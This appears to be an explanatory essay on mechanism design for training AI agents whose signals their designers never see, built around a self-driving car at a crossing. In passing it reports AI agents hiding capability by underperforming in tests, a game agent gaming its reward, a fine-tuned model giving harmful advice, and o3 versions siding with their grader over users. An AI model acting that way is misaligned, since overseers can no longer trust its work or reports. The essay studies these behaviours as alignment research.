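# Training AI agents to act on information their designers never see

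## The designer, the agent and the signal only the agent sees

Anyone who trains an AI agent and then lets it act alone has to settle in advance how it will respond to information the trainer will not see. For example, a self-driving car may approach a pedestrian crossing where a parked van blocks part of the view. Its sensors may pick up a faint shape behind the van's bumper, and within a fraction of a second the car brakes or drives on. Its engineers cannot look at the reading first. They influenced the decision months earlier, when they chose what to reward, which recordings to train on and how much to let the car do on its own. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, by the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), starts from the same problem in agents that manage inboxes, place trades and run code.

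Something close to the crossing case happened on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries, according to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said the child had entered the road outside the crosswalk, and Waymo said its car had performed exactly as planned. In such a case, the plan is a rule that people set before they knew a child would be in the road.

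### The terms, and why the designer picks a rule

The *designer* is the person or organisation that trains the agent and decides how to deploy it. The *agent* is the trained system that receives signals and acts on them. The *state* is the fact about the world that determines which action is best; at the crossing, it is whether a pedestrian is in the road. No car has direct access to the state. Roff (2018) explains in *The folly of trolleys* that sensors have limited range and fidelity, other objects block their view, and the street changes while the computer is still processing the last reading. The car instead receives a *private signal*, which is information about the state that the designer does not see before the agent acts. The signal is still private if an engineer reads the log that evening, because the car has already acted by then.

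A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every signal. An engineer who fixes the action "brake" in advance makes the car brake whatever its sensors return. The policy "brake on a medium or high reading" lets the car's behaviour depend on facts that the engineer never learns. Roff doubts that any engineer could plan for the particular choices a car will face. In The Conversation's *The everyday ethical challenges of self-driving cars*, a philosopher who worked with car engineers at Stanford writes that "Algorithms become policy", since every car with the same software follows the same rule at every crossing.

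Outside toy cases nobody writes the policy down. The designer trains a network and a policy comes out, so what the designer really chooses is a *training strategy*. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define it as a package of three things:

- a training objective, that is, the reward or loss function;
- a sampling procedure, which builds the dataset by selecting the conditions under which to collect data and the policies the agent follows meanwhile;
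- an algorithm, which takes an initial agent and the dataset and outputs a retrained agent.

They also require the objective to depend only on variables that the developers can observe. If nobody on the team can tell whether a pedestrian stood behind the van in a recording, the reward for that recording cannot depend directly on whether one did.

A variable is *latent* for a party that cannot observe it directly, even if someone else can. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune. Astronomers had inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. Friedl and colleagues also treat a trained agent as a map that gives a policy for each set of conditions. Its behaviour can therefore change after a *distribution shift*, when the situations it meets differ from those in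 its training data. Suppose a weather-reporting system learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero. If its reward depends on the actual weather, a capable system stops reporting "no wind" and infers the wind from its other measurements.

### The crossing in numbers

Suppose that a pedestrian is in the road on 2% of approaches to the crossing. This is the *prior*, the probability of the state before the car takes the signal into account. The sensor gives a low, medium or high reading, with probabilities that depend on the state. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The *posterior* is the probability of a pedestrian given the reading. It is easiest to find by counting cases in an imagined 10,000 approaches, 200 with a pedestrian and 9,800 without.

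| Reading | Probability if a pedestrian is there | Probability if not | Approaches with this reading | Of these, with a pedestrian | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | 0.80 | 7,850 | 10 | 0.13% |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1,716 | 50 | 2.9% |
| High | 0.70 | 0.03 | 434 | 140 | 32% |

Bayes' rule is the same calculation done with probabilities. After a medium reading, the probability of a pedestrian is (0.02 × 0.25) / (0.02 × 0.25 + 0.98 × 0.17) = 0.005 / 0.1716, or about 2.9%. Even after a high reading, a pedestrian is less likely than not, because empty crossings are so common that they produce 294 high readings, while crossings with a pedestrian produce 140.

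A needless stop carries a loss of 1, and failing to stop for a pedestrian carries a loss of 99. If the posterior probability of a pedestrian is p, braking has an expected loss of 1 − p and driving on has an expected loss of 99p. Braking has the lower expected loss when 99p > 1 − p, or p > 0.01, so the car should brake on medium and high readings. Two actions and three readings allow eight deterministic policies, four of which are worth comparing.

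| Policy | Pedestrians the car does not stop for, per 10,000 approaches | Needless stops, per 10,000 approaches | Expected cost per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 200 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Brake on high only | 60 | 294 | 0.623 |
| Brake on medium and high | 10 | 1,960 | 0.295 |
| Always brake | 0 | 9,800 | 0.98 |

A designer who had to pick one action for every approach would pick braking, because the prior of 2% is already above the threshold. The average loss would then be 0.98 per approach. Letting the car respond to its reading lowers the loss to 0.295, so the signal saves 0.685 per approach even though the designer never sees it. To find the best rule, the designer needed only the prior, the probabilities of the readings and the losses. A designer who saw every reading would give the same orders, so hiding the reading does no harm in this example. It becomes a problem when the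 designer does not know the numbers in the first table or cannot get the agent to follow the rule.

The best rule still drives on in front of 10 pedestrians out of 200. One bad outcome is therefore weak evidence against a rule, and the fact that the car followed its plan is no evidence that the plan was good. The figure of 99 is also open to dispute, because it reflects how much delay to accept for how much safety. As The Conversation points out, no car moving faster than walking pace can be sure of avoiding a child who runs out at the last second, but walking pace is far too slow for traffic.

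Roff would object that the example treats the decision as a single choice, when a real car makes a sequence of decisions and can slow down and look again. The same arithmetic covers this case, because the posterior after one reading becomes the prior for the next. If the two readings are independent given the state, a low reading followed by a high one takes the probability from 2% down to 0.13% and back up to 2.9%. The car carries this running probability forward, so Roff describes a policy as a map from beliefs to actions.

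### Who lacks which information

The designer of the crossing rule lacks only the reading. Other people involved in training may also lack something, and the remedies differ.

- The agent sees more than the designer at deployment. This is the situation at the crossing, and a good rule deals with it.
- The evaluator, meaning the person or system whose judgement of the agent's behaviour becomes its training feedback, sees less than the agent during training. A reviewer who cannot spot the pedestrian in the footage will mark a correct stop as a needless one, and the mark goes into the training.
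- A demonstrator sees more than the learner. A human driver may slow down because a passer-by waves, and if the car's cameras miss the wave, the recording contains the braking without the reason for it.
- The designer does not know the agent's aims or its *capability*, which covers both the actions it can carry out and the quality of the information it can obtain. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory around this case, in which an agent may also hide some of what it can do by underperforming in tests.
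- The designer has the data but cannot interpret it. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and LiDAR (laser range-finding) measurements to a human. The human receives the same LiDAR points as the drone and can make nothing of them, while the drone may have good estimates of the shape and distance of the objects around it.

Better logging helps an engineer who merely sees the reading too late. It does nothing for the drone's operator, who has every measurement already.

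### Hired agents and built agents

Economists studied agents with private information long before anyone could train an AI agent. In their terms, a *principal*, such as an owner, delegates a task to an *agent*, such as a manager. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1996) gave its economics prize to James Mirrlees and William Vickrey, it listed examples of the problems they had made tractable, such as an insurer that cannot fully observe how careful its customers are and a government that sets income tax without knowing how productive each citizen is. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, traces another line of the subject to Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that economic institutions serve to communicate information scattered among many people. In 1972 Leo Hurwicz asked what incentive people have to communicate it.

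Myerson gives a small example of a sale in which the seller has an incentive to lie. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, with equal chances, and each party knows only their own value. A mediator asks both for their values and, if the buyer's is higher, sets the price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at $0 expects a profit of $30 from telling the truth and $45 from claiming that it is worth $80. The mediator's rule would have worked with true reports, but it fails because the seller benefits from a higher price.

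Private information does this kind of damage only when there is also a conflict of interest. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner worked out the case without conflict in 1972 as the theory of teams, whose members have different information but share one objective. A car that minimised exactly the designer's costs would be on the designer's team in this sense, and would gain nothing by treating a medium reading as a low one.

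Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came close to calling a built agent a team-mate. The agents that economists model are people with desires of their own. In AI, they argued, misalignment arises entirely from the information asymmetry between principal and agent, because a designer who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. Their asymmetry is the reverse of the one at the crossing, since in their model the human knows the reward function and the robot does not. The two can occur together. The car has the reading, the designer knows how bad it is to hit someone, and good braking requires both. Suppose the designer set the penalty for hitting someone at 9 when it should have been 99. Even with no desires of its own, the car would then brake only when the chance of a pedestrian reached 10%. It would drive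 on at medium readings, and the designer would lose 0.623 per approach by the true figures.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) doubted that designers could avoid errors in reward functions by taking more care. Employment contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every contingency, or describe each one so that a court could verify it, and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that once the stated reward differs from the intended one, designer and agent are in a strategic relationship, each doing well by its own measure at the other's expense. The reward specification creates this conflict of interest, since the agent had no competing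 interests of its own.

A more direct problem with the 2016 position is that it assumes a correct reward function, once written, becomes the agent's aim. This is reasonable for a program that computes its best action from an explicit reward function, but much less so for a trained neural network. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) write that AI agents optimise, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They cite a language model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code. It also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin, which nobody had put in the objective. Bergemann and colleagues likewise treat an agent's preferences as a by-product of training, unknown to the designer. It therefore seems right to keep the economists' agent, whose aims are unknown, as a working model, even though AI agents are not hired.

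The means of influence change when the agent is an AI. The legal analysis *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that incentive schemes for people rely on their self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that some failures come from a lack of competence, which no bonus would fix. But Bergemann and colleagues note that rewards for an AI agent need not cost money and have no upper limit. Hadfield and Koh add that a designer can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences in a way that an employer cannot choose an employee's.

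The largest difference is when the reward arrives. In Vickrey's auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so everyone does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. The auction takes the bidders' aims as given, but, as Friedl and colleagues point out, the auctioneer must actually hand over the object. A training strategy must instead shape the agent's aims so that the right behaviour carries over to situations where no reward follows, such as when the car brakes at the crossing. Friedl and colleagues prove that correct feedback during training does not in general guarantee this.

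## Which responses to a hidden signal can rewards induce?

Suppose for now that the agent receives its reward when it acts, as the winner of an auction receives the prize. A policy is *implementable* if some available reward scheme makes following it the agent's best choice. A designer who never sees the signal can still implement many policies that depend on it, but some cannot be implemented however large the rewards are. Which policies are implementable depends on the agent's preferences and on what the designer can observe afterwards.

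### When the agent shares the designer's goal

An agent with the designer's goal and the designer's prior needs no extra reward. Write v(a, θ) for the designer's payoff when the agent takes action a in state θ, and a(s) for the action that a policy prescribes after signal s. The expected payoff of the whole policy is

E[v(a(s), θ)] = Σₛ P(s) × E[v(a(s), θ) | s].

This is the law of total expectation. The overall average equals the sum of the averages after each signal, each weighted by how often that signal occurs. The action after a medium reading affects only one term of the sum, so an agent that picks the best action after each reading maximizes every term and therefore the sum. At the crossing, the low, medium and high readings contribute 0.099, 0.167 and 0.029 to the best policy's expected cost of 0.295. If the car drove on after a medium reading, that reading's contribution would rise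 to 0.495 and the other two would not change.

The argument assumes that designer and agent would draw the same probability from the same reading. Bergemann and colleagues allow them to start from different priors, so that they agree on how the sensor works but not on how often a pedestrian is in the road. Suppose the car's training recordings came mostly from empty streets, so its prior is 0.2% while the designer's is 2%. A medium reading then raises the car's probability only to 0.29%, below the 1% threshold for braking, and it drives on. Even though the car has exactly the designer's losses, its expected loss is 0.623 per approach under the designer's prior. Small disagreements do no harm here, because with only three readings any prior between about 0.7% and 13.9% leads to the same policy. No reading can raise a prior of zero, so Bergemann and colleagues assume that the agent never rules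 out a state the designer considers possible.

The sum also treats the frequency of each signal as fixed, which is wrong when other people learn the policy and change what they do. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) considers two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road. Each can drive aggressively or defensively. Aggression is better for each car whatever the other does, but both are better off if both drive defensively than if both drive aggressively. Since the cars run the same algorithm, whoever writes it chooses for both. Conitzer concludes that the designer has a strong form of commitment power "and might as well use it".

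Conitzer's cars receive no private signal, but adding one gives a case in which a car does better by ignoring it. Suppose drivers in a side street sometimes nose out to make the car give way, and its sensors detect this. Giving way then incurs a penalty of 1 for the delay, while holding course incurs a penalty of 3 because both vehicles have to brake hard, so giving way is better each time. But if local drivers know that the car always gives way, they nose out on, say, 60% of approaches, and the average penalty is 0.6. If they know that it never does, they nose out on 5%, and the average penalty is 0.15. The best policy here is therefore never to give way, and a car that reconsidered after each signal would lose the benefit of that policy.

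The commitment works only if it is visible, and Conitzer is wary of extending it to cases where it cannot work. Under functional decision theory, which he discusses, an agent generally acts as it would have precommitted to act. Conitzer imagines a perfect predictor that pays an agent $100 if it believes the agent would otherwise do something disastrous for everyone. Under the theory, the agent should go through with the disaster even if it hears of the arrangement only after the predictor has decided not to pay. Conitzer finds this unacceptable. A car that holds its course against a driver who has never heard of its policy is in a similar position, since it loses the 3 and deters nobody.

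Conitzer also describes a case in which the right posterior is disputed. A driver-assistance system acts only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half of the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. Philosophers disagree about an equivalent puzzle, known as Sleeping Beauty, and their answers imply that when the system has to act, the probability that the driver is careful is either 1/2 or 1/3. A designer who chooses the policy directly can count interventions instead. A hundred cars produce 150 interventions, 50 of them for careful drivers, so if losses add up across interventions, the policy should give careful drivers a weight of 1/3.

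### Rewards that depend only on the action

Now suppose the agent has its own preferences, which the designer knows. U(a, s) is the agent's expected payoff from action a after signal s. The designer announces a reward r(a) that depends only on the action, and can prohibit an action by setting its reward to minus infinity. After signal s, the agent takes the action with the highest U(a, s) + r(a).

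Bergemann and colleagues prove, as Lemma 1 of their paper, exactly which policies such rewards can support. Take any set of signals, arrange them in a circle, and let the agent take after each signal the action that the policy prescribes for the next one. If some swap of this kind raises the total of the agent's own payoffs, no reward scheme supports the policy. If none does, a suitable scheme exists. In symbols, every cycle of signals s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, in which s₁ comes after sₙ, must satisfy

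[U(a(s₁), s₁) − U(a(s₂), s₁)] + [U(a(s₂), s₂) − U(a(s₃), s₂)] + … + [U(a(sₙ), sₙ) − U(a(s₁), sₙ)] ≥ 0.

Economists call this condition *cyclical monotonicity*. Rewards don't appear in it because the swap doesn't change their total. The agent takes the same actions, each still once, but after the wrong signals.

The proof is short when there are two signals, s and t. Suppose the policy prescribes action x after s and a different action y after t, and let d = r(x) − r(y) be the extra reward for choosing x over y.

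- After s, the agent must do at least as well with x, so d ≥ U(y, s) − U(x, s).
- After t, it must do at least as well with y, so d ≤ U(y, t) − U(x, t).

A number d that meets both requirements exists exactly when the lower limit is no greater than the upper limit. Rearranging gives [U(x, s) − U(y, s)] + [U(y, t) − U(x, t)] ≥ 0, which is the condition for a cycle of two signals. The designer then prohibits all other actions. The condition allows the agent to prefer y by a wide margin after both signals, as long as the margin is no wider after s than after t.

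One direction of the general proof is the same. If a reward scheme supports the policy, then at each signal in the cycle the agent gains nothing by taking the next signal's action, and the rewards cancel when these inequalities are added. For the other direction, Bergemann and colleagues construct the rewards. An arrow runs from each signal to every other signal, labeled with the agent's gain in its own payoff from taking the action meant for the signal at the arrow's tip. Under the condition, no round trip along the arrows has a positive total. Each signal therefore has a finite largest total over all paths that start from it, and the designer pays this total as the reward for that signal's action. One path from s goes first to t and then follows the best path from t, so the largest total at s is at least the gain from taking t's action at s plus the largest total at t. The reward the agent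 gives up by switching to t's action is therefore at least as large as what it gains.

Checking pairs of signals is not enough once there are three actions. Suppose three readings call for three different actions, and after each reading the car would gain 1 from the action meant for the next reading and lose 2 from the action meant for the previous one. Every pair passes, since swapping its two actions would lose the car 1 overall. But the car would gain 3 in total by taking the next reading's action after every reading. To induce the intended actions, the rewards would have to make the first action worth at least 1 more than the second, the second at least 1 more than the third, and the third at least 1 more than the first, which is impossible.

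At the crossing, the car can either drive on or brake. Suppose it gains 1 from driving on when the crossing is empty, loses 4 from driving on when a pedestrian is there, and gets 0 from braking. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, the expected value of driving on is (1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p. Without a bonus for braking, the car would brake only when p exceeds 20%, which happens only after a high reading. The value of driving on is 0.994 after a low reading, 0.854 after a medium one and −0.613 after a high one. Any bonus between about 0.855 and 0.993 therefore induces the designer's policy, which is to brake after a medium or high reading and drive on after a low one.

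| Bonus for braking | Readings on which the car brakes | Designer's expected cost per approach |
|---|---|---|
| −0.613 or less (a charge for braking) | None | 1.98 |
| −0.612 to 0.854 | High | 0.623 |
| 0.855 to 0.993 | Medium and high | 0.295 |
| 0.994 or more | All | 0.98 |

As the bonus rises, the car moves through all four policies compared earlier. No bonus can induce any of the other four deterministic policies, such as braking only on a low reading. A bonus of 0.95 makes the car brake exactly when p exceeds 1%, as the designer would, so the same bonus would still be right if the engineers fitted a better sensor. But choosing this bonus requires knowing the car's preferences well. If the car valued going at 1.1 − 5p, it would drive on after a medium reading under the same bonus.

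Suppose instead that training has left the car with a habit of speeding up to clear a crossing before anyone steps out, so that it values going at 1 + 5p. Going is now worth 1.006 after a low reading and 1.146 after a medium one. The bonus would have to be above 1.146 to make the car brake on medium and below 1.006 to keep it moving on low, which is impossible. The car would gain 0.14 by swapping the two prescribed actions, so the policy fails the condition in Lemma 1. The designer's best option is to make the car brake every time, which gives a loss of 0.98, the same as for a car without a sensor.

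Rewards can correct an agent's bias of any size if the bias is the same in every state. In a model that Bergemann and colleagues use repeatedly, the state is a number θ, the designer wants the action a to equal θ, and the agent wants to overshoot it by a fixed *bias* b. The designer's payoff is −(a − θ)² and the agent's is −(a − θ − b)². Let θ be the safe speed on a stretch of road and b be 10 km/h. A charge of 2b per km/h makes the car choose exactly the safe speed, because −(a − θ − b)² − 2ba is largest at a = θ. The designer never learns the safe speed. If the designer estimates the bias at 8 km/h and sets the charge accordingly, the car drives 2 km/h too fast. A constant charge can't cancel the disagreement of the car that values going at 1 + 5p, because that car disagrees with the designer about which way the signal should change its action.

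This restriction arises only because the agent's signal is private. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if the agent receives no private signal and the designer knows its preferences and abilities, rewards can support any action it can carry out. If the designer is also unsure about those preferences or abilities, a similar condition applies to what the agent claims about itself. A computer can quickly check whether rewards support a given policy, because the inequalities are linear. Finding the best implementable policy is harder unless signals and actions have a natural order. They do at the crossing, so the designer only has to choose the lowest reading at which the agent should brake.

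### Rewards that depend on the outcome

If footage later shows whether anyone was in the road, the reward can depend on that state θ as well as the action a. The designer can then set the reward to r(a, θ) = v(a, θ) − u(a, θ), where v is the designer's payoff and u is the agent's payoff before rewards. The agent's total payoff becomes u + (v − u) = v, the same as the designer's, so by the law of total expectation it does best by using its signal as the designer would. This works even for the car that speeds up in danger.

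| Action and state | Designer's payoff | Own payoff of the 1 − 5p car | Its reward | Own payoff of the 1 + 5p car | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on, crossing empty | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Drive on, pedestrian there | −99 | −4 | −95 | 6 | −105 |
| Brake, crossing empty | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brake, pedestrian there | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The designer no longer needs to know which readings the sensor can give or how often it gives each one. The braking bonus had to lie between the value of going after a low reading and the value of going after a medium one, whereas in this scheme only the car needs to know the reading. Bergemann and colleagues use the same cancelling term in a scheme for several agents, and also prohibit every action except the one the designer wants.

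Large rewards can replace some of the exact knowledge of the agent's payoff that the subtraction seems to require. If the designer sets the reward to ten times v and subtracts nothing, both cars in the table brake when p exceeds about 1.1%, although their own preferences point in opposite directions. The designer can scale rewards up this way because rewards for an AI agent need not cost money. Scaling doesn't help when the reward depends only on the action, because a braking bonus ten times as large makes the car brake every time. With rewards this large, the agent's own preferences also no longer have enough weight to correct a mistake in v, such as the penalty of 9 that should have been 99.

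Rewarding outcomes does not resolve a disagreement about priors either. The car computes its expected reward with its own probabilities, so a car with a prior of 0.2% would still drive on after a medium reading.

### What coarse measurements still permit

The designer often observes the action or the state only roughly. Bergemann and colleagues classify reward schemes by how precisely the designer measures each, assuming that rewards can be arbitrarily large.

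| | State not measured | State measured coarsely | State measured exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action not measured | No influence | Scores for the agent's beliefs, as far as the measurement separates them | Scores for the agent's beliefs about the state |
| Action measured coarsely | Rewards for groups of actions | Rewards for groups of actions that vary with the measured state | Rewards for groups of actions that vary with the state |
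| Action measured exactly | A reward for each action, the same in every state | A reward for each action that varies with the measured state | A reward for every action in every state, which gives the designer the best possible result |

How much the designer loses in the middle column depends on whether the measurement is noisy or lumps different states together. Suppose the footage misses half of the pedestrians, at random, and never shows one who wasn't there. The designer can set a penalty of 198 for driving on when a pedestrian appears in the footage. For braking, the designer can give a reward of 1 when a pedestrian appears and a penalty of 1 when nobody does. The average penalty for driving on is then 99 if a pedestrian was there and 0 if not, and the average penalty for braking is 0 if a pedestrian was there and 1 if not, as in the designer's own payoff. The economist Gary Becker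 modelled crime in a similar way, with an offender who weighs the gain against the probability of detection and the severity of the penalty. *Alignment as equilibrium design* (2026), a blog post about language models that audit each other, starts from this model. The larger penalty fully substitutes for better footage only if the designer knows the detection rate and the car cannot lower it, for instance by choosing a lane that its cameras cover badly.

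If the record reads "object in the road" for both a person and a drifting plastic bag, the reward for each action is the same in both cases, whatever penalties the designer sets, even though the car's sensors may well tell the two apart. Within that category the designer can reward only actions, so Lemma 1 applies again. The car can treat people and bags differently in the right way only if its own preferences already lean that way. A rough record of the action also limits what the designer can reward. If the log contains only the time the car took to pass the crossing, the designer cannot reward gentle braking over a late emergency stop that took equally long.

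In the top row, the designer knows something about the state and nothing about the action, but can still reward an accurate forecast. Suppose the car reports a probability q that a pedestrian is there, and receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if one was and q² if not. If the car believes the probability is p, its expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = p. The car therefore does best by reporting what it believes, whatever its preferences about braking, provided the report does not affect anything else it cares about. Bergemann and colleagues add that such scores cannot reveal differences in preferences or capability. These scores also leave the car free to ignore its own forecast when it acts.

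### Does a trained system have preferences to add rewards to?

All these results add a reward to a payoff u that the agent already has, but a trained network may not have one. Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings of "AI preferences". On the literal reading, preferences are rewards, so a system prefers whatever training has reinforced, even if nobody can say exactly what that was. On the metaphorical reading, "preferences" is shorthand for coherent behaviour, meaning choices stable and consistent enough that an observer can describe the system as if it were maximising some utility function. In their closing discussion they add a normative reading, on which preference maximisation is a benchmark that strong systems should approach when they compete in markets.

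In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) rejects a common version of the literal reading, in which a system trained on rewards comes to want reward. In the training methods he discusses, reward arrives after an action and makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin becomes better at recognising rubbish and putting it away, and it need not think about reward for this to happen. If Turner is right, the braking bonus changes a car's preference for going, and the car does not weigh the bonus against that preference.

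For one widely used form of training there is a precise sense in which reward does add to what was there before. Developers often tune a language model with rewards while penalising it for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that for a fixed reward r and penalty weight β this objective has a single best policy, in which

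new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(r/β).

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy towards responses with high reward. The tilt adds a reward term to the reference policy's log-probability for each response.

The formula leads to a result similar to Lemma 1. Suppose that, before tuning, the car brakes on 1% of low readings, 20% of medium ones and 90% of high ones. A braking bonus multiplies the odds of braking by the same factor after every reading. With a factor of 20, the rates become 17%, 83% and 99%. If the reference policy had braked more often on low readings than on medium ones, the tuned policy would do so too, whatever the bonus. A designer can therefore take the lemma's warning seriously without believing that the car wants anything. However, the formula describes the exact optimum, which real training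 only approximates. Training also changes weights that the network uses for every reading, so training on one reading can change how the car responds to another.

Turner's prediction about reward itself looks weaker than it did in 2022. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment that used synthetic documents to change what a model believed its grader would reward, so that the grader's wishes conflicted with those of users or developers. The experiment tested intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. These versions often sided with the grader, and the tendency grew over the run. Turner had written that he had not yet analysed language models that are pretrained and then trained with reinforcement learning, as o3 was. The choices of such a system do depend on the reward it expects, but that may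 not be the reward the designer set.

The metaphorical reading needs only stable choices, and there is a good deal of evidence for them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between tasks and then start work on the ones they chose. The more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones, in which a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. The models also avoided tedious tasks, although developers often reward them for doing such work. If that is right, a designer has to measure an agent's preferences because they cannot be inferred from the rewards used in training.

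Models' preferences are difficult to measure. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about stated preferences, the share of such answers ranged from 48% to 100%, which suggests that forced choices can create a ranking where a model has none. Wang and colleagues also forced a choice, but their models had to act on it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which choices changed with the order of the options or the persona the model was given. Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and suggest reading their results as conditional on it.

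Even a consistent ranking may not work as an incentive. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, estimated what seven models preferred, and the estimates predicted about 94% of further choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. Blind judges preferred texts written for high-ranked outcomes to texts written for low-ranked ones 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the model to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time. The experiment shows that a designer cannot take a ranking from a questionnaire, use it as u and expect promised rewards to add to it. It does not show that training rewards fail, because the incentives were promises in a prompt and no training followed.

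Training may also replace preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found broadly stable preferences in language models. Its researchers then fine-tuned an open model to have a risk tolerance they had chosen in advance, and the model's later choices closely matched that target. A designer who can do this to the car doesn't need a bonus between 0.855 and 0.993, and can instead train the car to value going at 1 − 100p, as the designer does.

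Incentives can also be analysed without assuming that the model has preferences. *Alignment as equilibrium design* treats an incentive as selection pressure, meaning that training makes some policies more likely and others less likely, whether or not the model weighs rewards. In the post's coding experiments, a controller kept adjusting the penalties for a model that wrote solutions and a model that audited them, which cut false solutions by about 32% compared with the strongest main baseline. A commenter objected that the approach assumes a reliable way of checking answers. Where nobody can check, the designer depends on how the model generalises, so its motives matter again. Mallen and Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, observe that several rival accounts of AI motives have the same justification, which is that a system with any of these motives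 would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. For example, a car that cares about pedestrians and a car that cares about its score can earn the same rewards at every crossing in training.

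## How the loss function and the mix of training data shape the response

Engineers usually train a car's network on thousands of recordings, each labeled with whether a pedestrian was in the road, rather than rewarding the car as it acts. A loss function scores every output against its label, and training adjusts the network to lower the total loss. The designer can then shape the response to a new reading by choosing how heavily each kind of error counts and how many cases of each kind go into the data.

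### From labels to probabilities

Take the 10,000 approaches to the crossing as training data. For each one the network outputs a number q between 0 and 1. The usual loss, called log loss or cross-entropy, is −log q if a pedestrian was there and −log(1 − q) if not. If n recordings share the same reading and k of them contain a pedestrian, their total loss is

−k log q − (n − k) log(1 − q).

This loss is smallest where k/q = (n − k)/(1 − q), which gives q = k/n. For the medium reading that is 50/1,716, or 2.9%, the same posterior that Bayes' rule gave. The network didn't need to be given the prior or the sensor's error rates, because it only had to match a frequency in the training data.

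A loss function is *strictly proper* if reporting the true probability always gives a lower expected loss than reporting any other. Log loss and the squared penalty for forecasts described earlier are strictly proper, but counting wrong labels is not. Even after a high reading, a pedestrian is probably absent, so a network that only had to name the more likely label would never report one, and a car that followed it would never brake.

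Real camera images never repeat exactly, so there are no identical recordings to count. The network has to treat similar images alike, and its output approximates the frequency of pedestrians within each group of images it doesn't distinguish. A network that confused medium and high readings would output 190/2,150, or 8.8%, for both. It would still be *calibrated*, meaning that pedestrians turn up as often as its outputs imply, but it would have learned less. Similarly, the output of a policy trained to copy human drivers approximates the share of drivers who braked in situations the policy doesn't distinguish.

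### The mix of cases acts as a prior

Bayes' rule in odds form multiplies the prior odds of a pedestrian by a factor that depends only on the sensor. At the crossing, this factor is 0.0625 for a low reading, 1.47 for a medium one and 23.3 for a high one. A trained network's prior odds come from the ratio of pedestrian to empty cases in its training data, so changing that ratio changes every output.

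| Share of pedestrian cases in the data | Output after a low reading | After a medium reading | After a high reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.29% | 4.5% |
| 2% | 0.13% | 2.9% | 32% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 27% | 85% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 60% | 96% |

Engineers often balance their data because the important cases are rare. A network trained on the balanced mix in the last row outputs 60% after a medium reading, although a pedestrian is there only 2.9% of the time. If the engineers know each class's share in the data and its true share on the street, they can correct the output for each class by multiplying it by the true share divided by the share in the data, and then rescaling so that the outputs add up to 1. In this example, the correction divides the odds of 1.47 by 49, which brings the output back to 2.9%. This method assumes that the data differ from the street only in how common pedestrian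 cases are. If the team added staged crossings in bright daylight to balance the data, the pedestrians also look different from those on the street, and multiplying by a constant factor can't correct for that.

Training on too few pedestrian cases is more dangerous than training on too many. Outside a school at closing time, a pedestrian might be in the road on 20% of approaches, so a car should brake even when the reading is low. A car trained on data with pedestrians in only 2% of cases drives on. A network can learn the local rate by itself if it can recognise the school gates and has enough recordings from such places.

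### Weights, copies and cut-offs

Now let each pedestrian case count w times in the loss. The total for one reading becomes −wk log q − (n − k) log(1 − q), and the best output is

q = wk / (wk + n − k) = wp / (wp + 1 − p),

where p = k/n is the posterior. Copying each pedestrian recording w times produces the same sum, so it leads to the same output. So, on average, does keeping only one in w of the empty recordings, because only the ratio between the two kinds of case matters.

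The weighted output is above 50% exactly when wp > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(1 + w). An engineer can therefore get the same decisions without changing the data or the loss by moving the cut-off from 50% to 1/(1 + w). With w = 99, the cut-off is 1%, the same threshold that followed from the designer's losses.

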